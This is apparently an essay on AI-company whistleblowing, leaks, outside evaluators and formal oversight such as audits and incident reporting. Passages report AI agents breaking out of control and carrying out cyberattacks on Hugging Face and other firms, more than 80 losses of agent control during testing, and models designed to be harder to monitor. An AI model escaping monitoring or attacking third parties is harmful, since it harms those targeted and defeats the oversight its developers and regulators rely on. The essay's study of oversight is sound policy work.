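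Concerned employees can make a company look responsible just by working there, and it's plausible that this weakens the case for law. But I know of no good measurement of the effect, and the events of 2026 mostly point the other way, because insiders can also supply evidence that a company isn't responsible. In June the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. When California later sued, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) placed the lawsuit in the context of months of public warnings from insiders.

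That evidence tends to arrive late. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) first made the two OpenAI employees' early warnings about monitoring public on 29 September, more than two months after the Hugging Face attack.

Anyone judging a company should ask what its safety staff can stop, and give it little credit for merely employing them. To show how much influence they have, a company could publish how many safety objections its staff raised in a year, how many it accepted and how many launches it delayed as a result. Staff being free to complain is a much weaker sign of influence. Tomek Korbak publicly praised OpenAI for letting him criticise it, not long before it dismissed him.

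### When insiders disagree or are wrong

Jasmine Wang guessed that the signatories of the July letter, nearly 1,400 of them by then, made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier companies (Zvi reproduces her post). The other 90 per cent or so may agree with the letter, disagree or never have seen it. Opinion inside the companies is so divided that a journalist or campaigner can find an insider to support almost any view, and the most alarmed insiders have the strongest reason to get in touch.

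People who take the danger seriously can still think that staff pressure would do harm. One safety researcher argued online that Anthropic was probably right to build more capable models, and that the world would be worse off if its employees had resisted harder. Whether or not the researcher is right, an employee's sincerity doesn't show that resisting would help.

#### The unilateralist's curse

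Disagreement becomes more dangerous when any one person can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens as soon as the keenest of them decides it's a good idea. The group will therefore act too often, even if each member is careful.

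Suppose 20 employees know a technique for making models more powerful but harder to monitor, and publishing it would be harmful. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that none of them does so is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 64 per cent.

The figure is lower if their mistakes are related. Colleagues who read the same papers and eat lunch together tend to be wrong about the same things. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 5 per cent. Real groups presumably fall in between.

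The Information's story of 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model may be a real case of a warning backfiring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused, but he also worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. The source hasn't come forward. They may have meant to raise the alarm about the design, but the story may also have encouraged rivals to copy it.

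The natural remedy is to consult colleagues before publishing. If at least three of the 20 had to judge publication safe, the chance of harmful publication would fall from 64 to about 8 per cent. But the same rule would block some useful disclosures. Suppose publication would do good and each employee has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to publish. Among 20 employees, the chance that at least one is willing is 99 per cent, and the chance that at least three are is 79 per cent. If only three people know the secret, all three would have to be willing, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent.

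Reporting to an authority avoids most of this trade-off. If an employee wrongly reports a danger to a regulator, officials lose some time, and they can consult other experts before the information goes any further. She needs to be much surer before publishing a dangerous technique, because she can't take it back.

Reporting to officials only helps if they are competent and willing to act. If they ignore a report, or the danger is too close to wait for them, publishing may be the better choice. An employee who publishes can often leave out the dangerous details. For example, she can reveal that a company skipped a test on hacking without explaining how to make a model hack.

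### Whether leaks make companies more secretive

A company that can't identify a leaker may restrict everyone, including outside evaluators uninvolved in the leak. OpenAI began a leak inquiry in September 2026 while it was negotiating with evaluators, so that autumn offers a rough test of this.

The leak inquiry probably made staff more guarded. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for mishandling information, not for raising concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this can't reassure their former colleagues, because a company that had retaliated against its critics would have every reason to say the same thing.

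Evaluators fared better than the researchers had feared. Mikita Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, as KJZZ reported. Instead, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two sides have still to agree the scope of a broader review of its monitoring.
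- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agreements with the firms support its commitments under the White House accord. But in September Altman had promised access like an employee's, and the agreements give much less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which staff they can talk to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good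 Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four firms would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. So if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

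I doubt the leak explains most of these limits, because OpenAI was guarded before it happened. During the summer Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. In August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. The July and August pilot with METR and Redwood Research also had strict terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo will at least be able to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

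At Anthropic, evaluators got wider access after Coxon's dissent, the best known of the autumn. He had criticised the company's strategy without revealing a model's design, which may be why he provoked less of a clampdown, though comparing two companies can't establish that. A company can limit a backlash by agreeing written rules, before any dispute begins, on what staff may tell evaluators. Korbak has asked for such rules, and Anthropic already has some.

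### What formal oversight can add

The table compares four kinds of formal oversight with reliance on volunteers.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Where it still depends on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits | Regular checks on every large developer, including those whose staff are content | Staff have to explain the systems and keep honest records |
| Incident reporting | A deadline, and figures that officials can compare across companies | Somebody has to notice the incident and treat it as serious |
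| Embedded evaluators | Months of access in which to test a claim | Staff have to show them where to look |
| Protected reporting channels | Somewhere to take a concern other than the press | Somebody has to come forward |

The case for incident reporting may be the strongest. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California then opened a formal investigation. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no whistleblower had made public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the total was more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had discovered.

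The state struggled to get details even with formal powers. It complained that its subpoenas had produced little beyond published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A lawsuit may bring out more. EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a statement from a coalition of civic groups, argued that the trial between Elon Musk and Altman had revealed new evidence about OpenAI's governance. But trials are slow, and a company can't report or hand over records of incidents it never noticed. The two employees who complained about monitoring were warning OpenAI that it could miss incidents in this way.

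Independent audits would cover companies where no employee raises concerns. Congress is debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026, has published a framework that defines four levels of assurance an audit can provide, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, so the design of audits also draws on what former insiders know.

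Auditors also have far too much to read. METR's team had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An employee who knows which log matters could save such a team weeks of work. In the study of corporate fraud, employees detected more cases than auditors did.

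Evaluators currently get only the terms that each company will accept. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than those in the lowest and can publish on much the same terms as METR. A law could require every large developer to provide at least the highest tier of access and let a regulator choose the evaluator.

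It could also require evaluators to interview whole teams in private. If only one person on a team of 20 asks to speak to an evaluator, her managers will know whom to suspect when a criticism appears. Routinely interviewing all 20 would let her raise the same concern without standing out, and would let the evaluator find out whether the other 19 agree with her.
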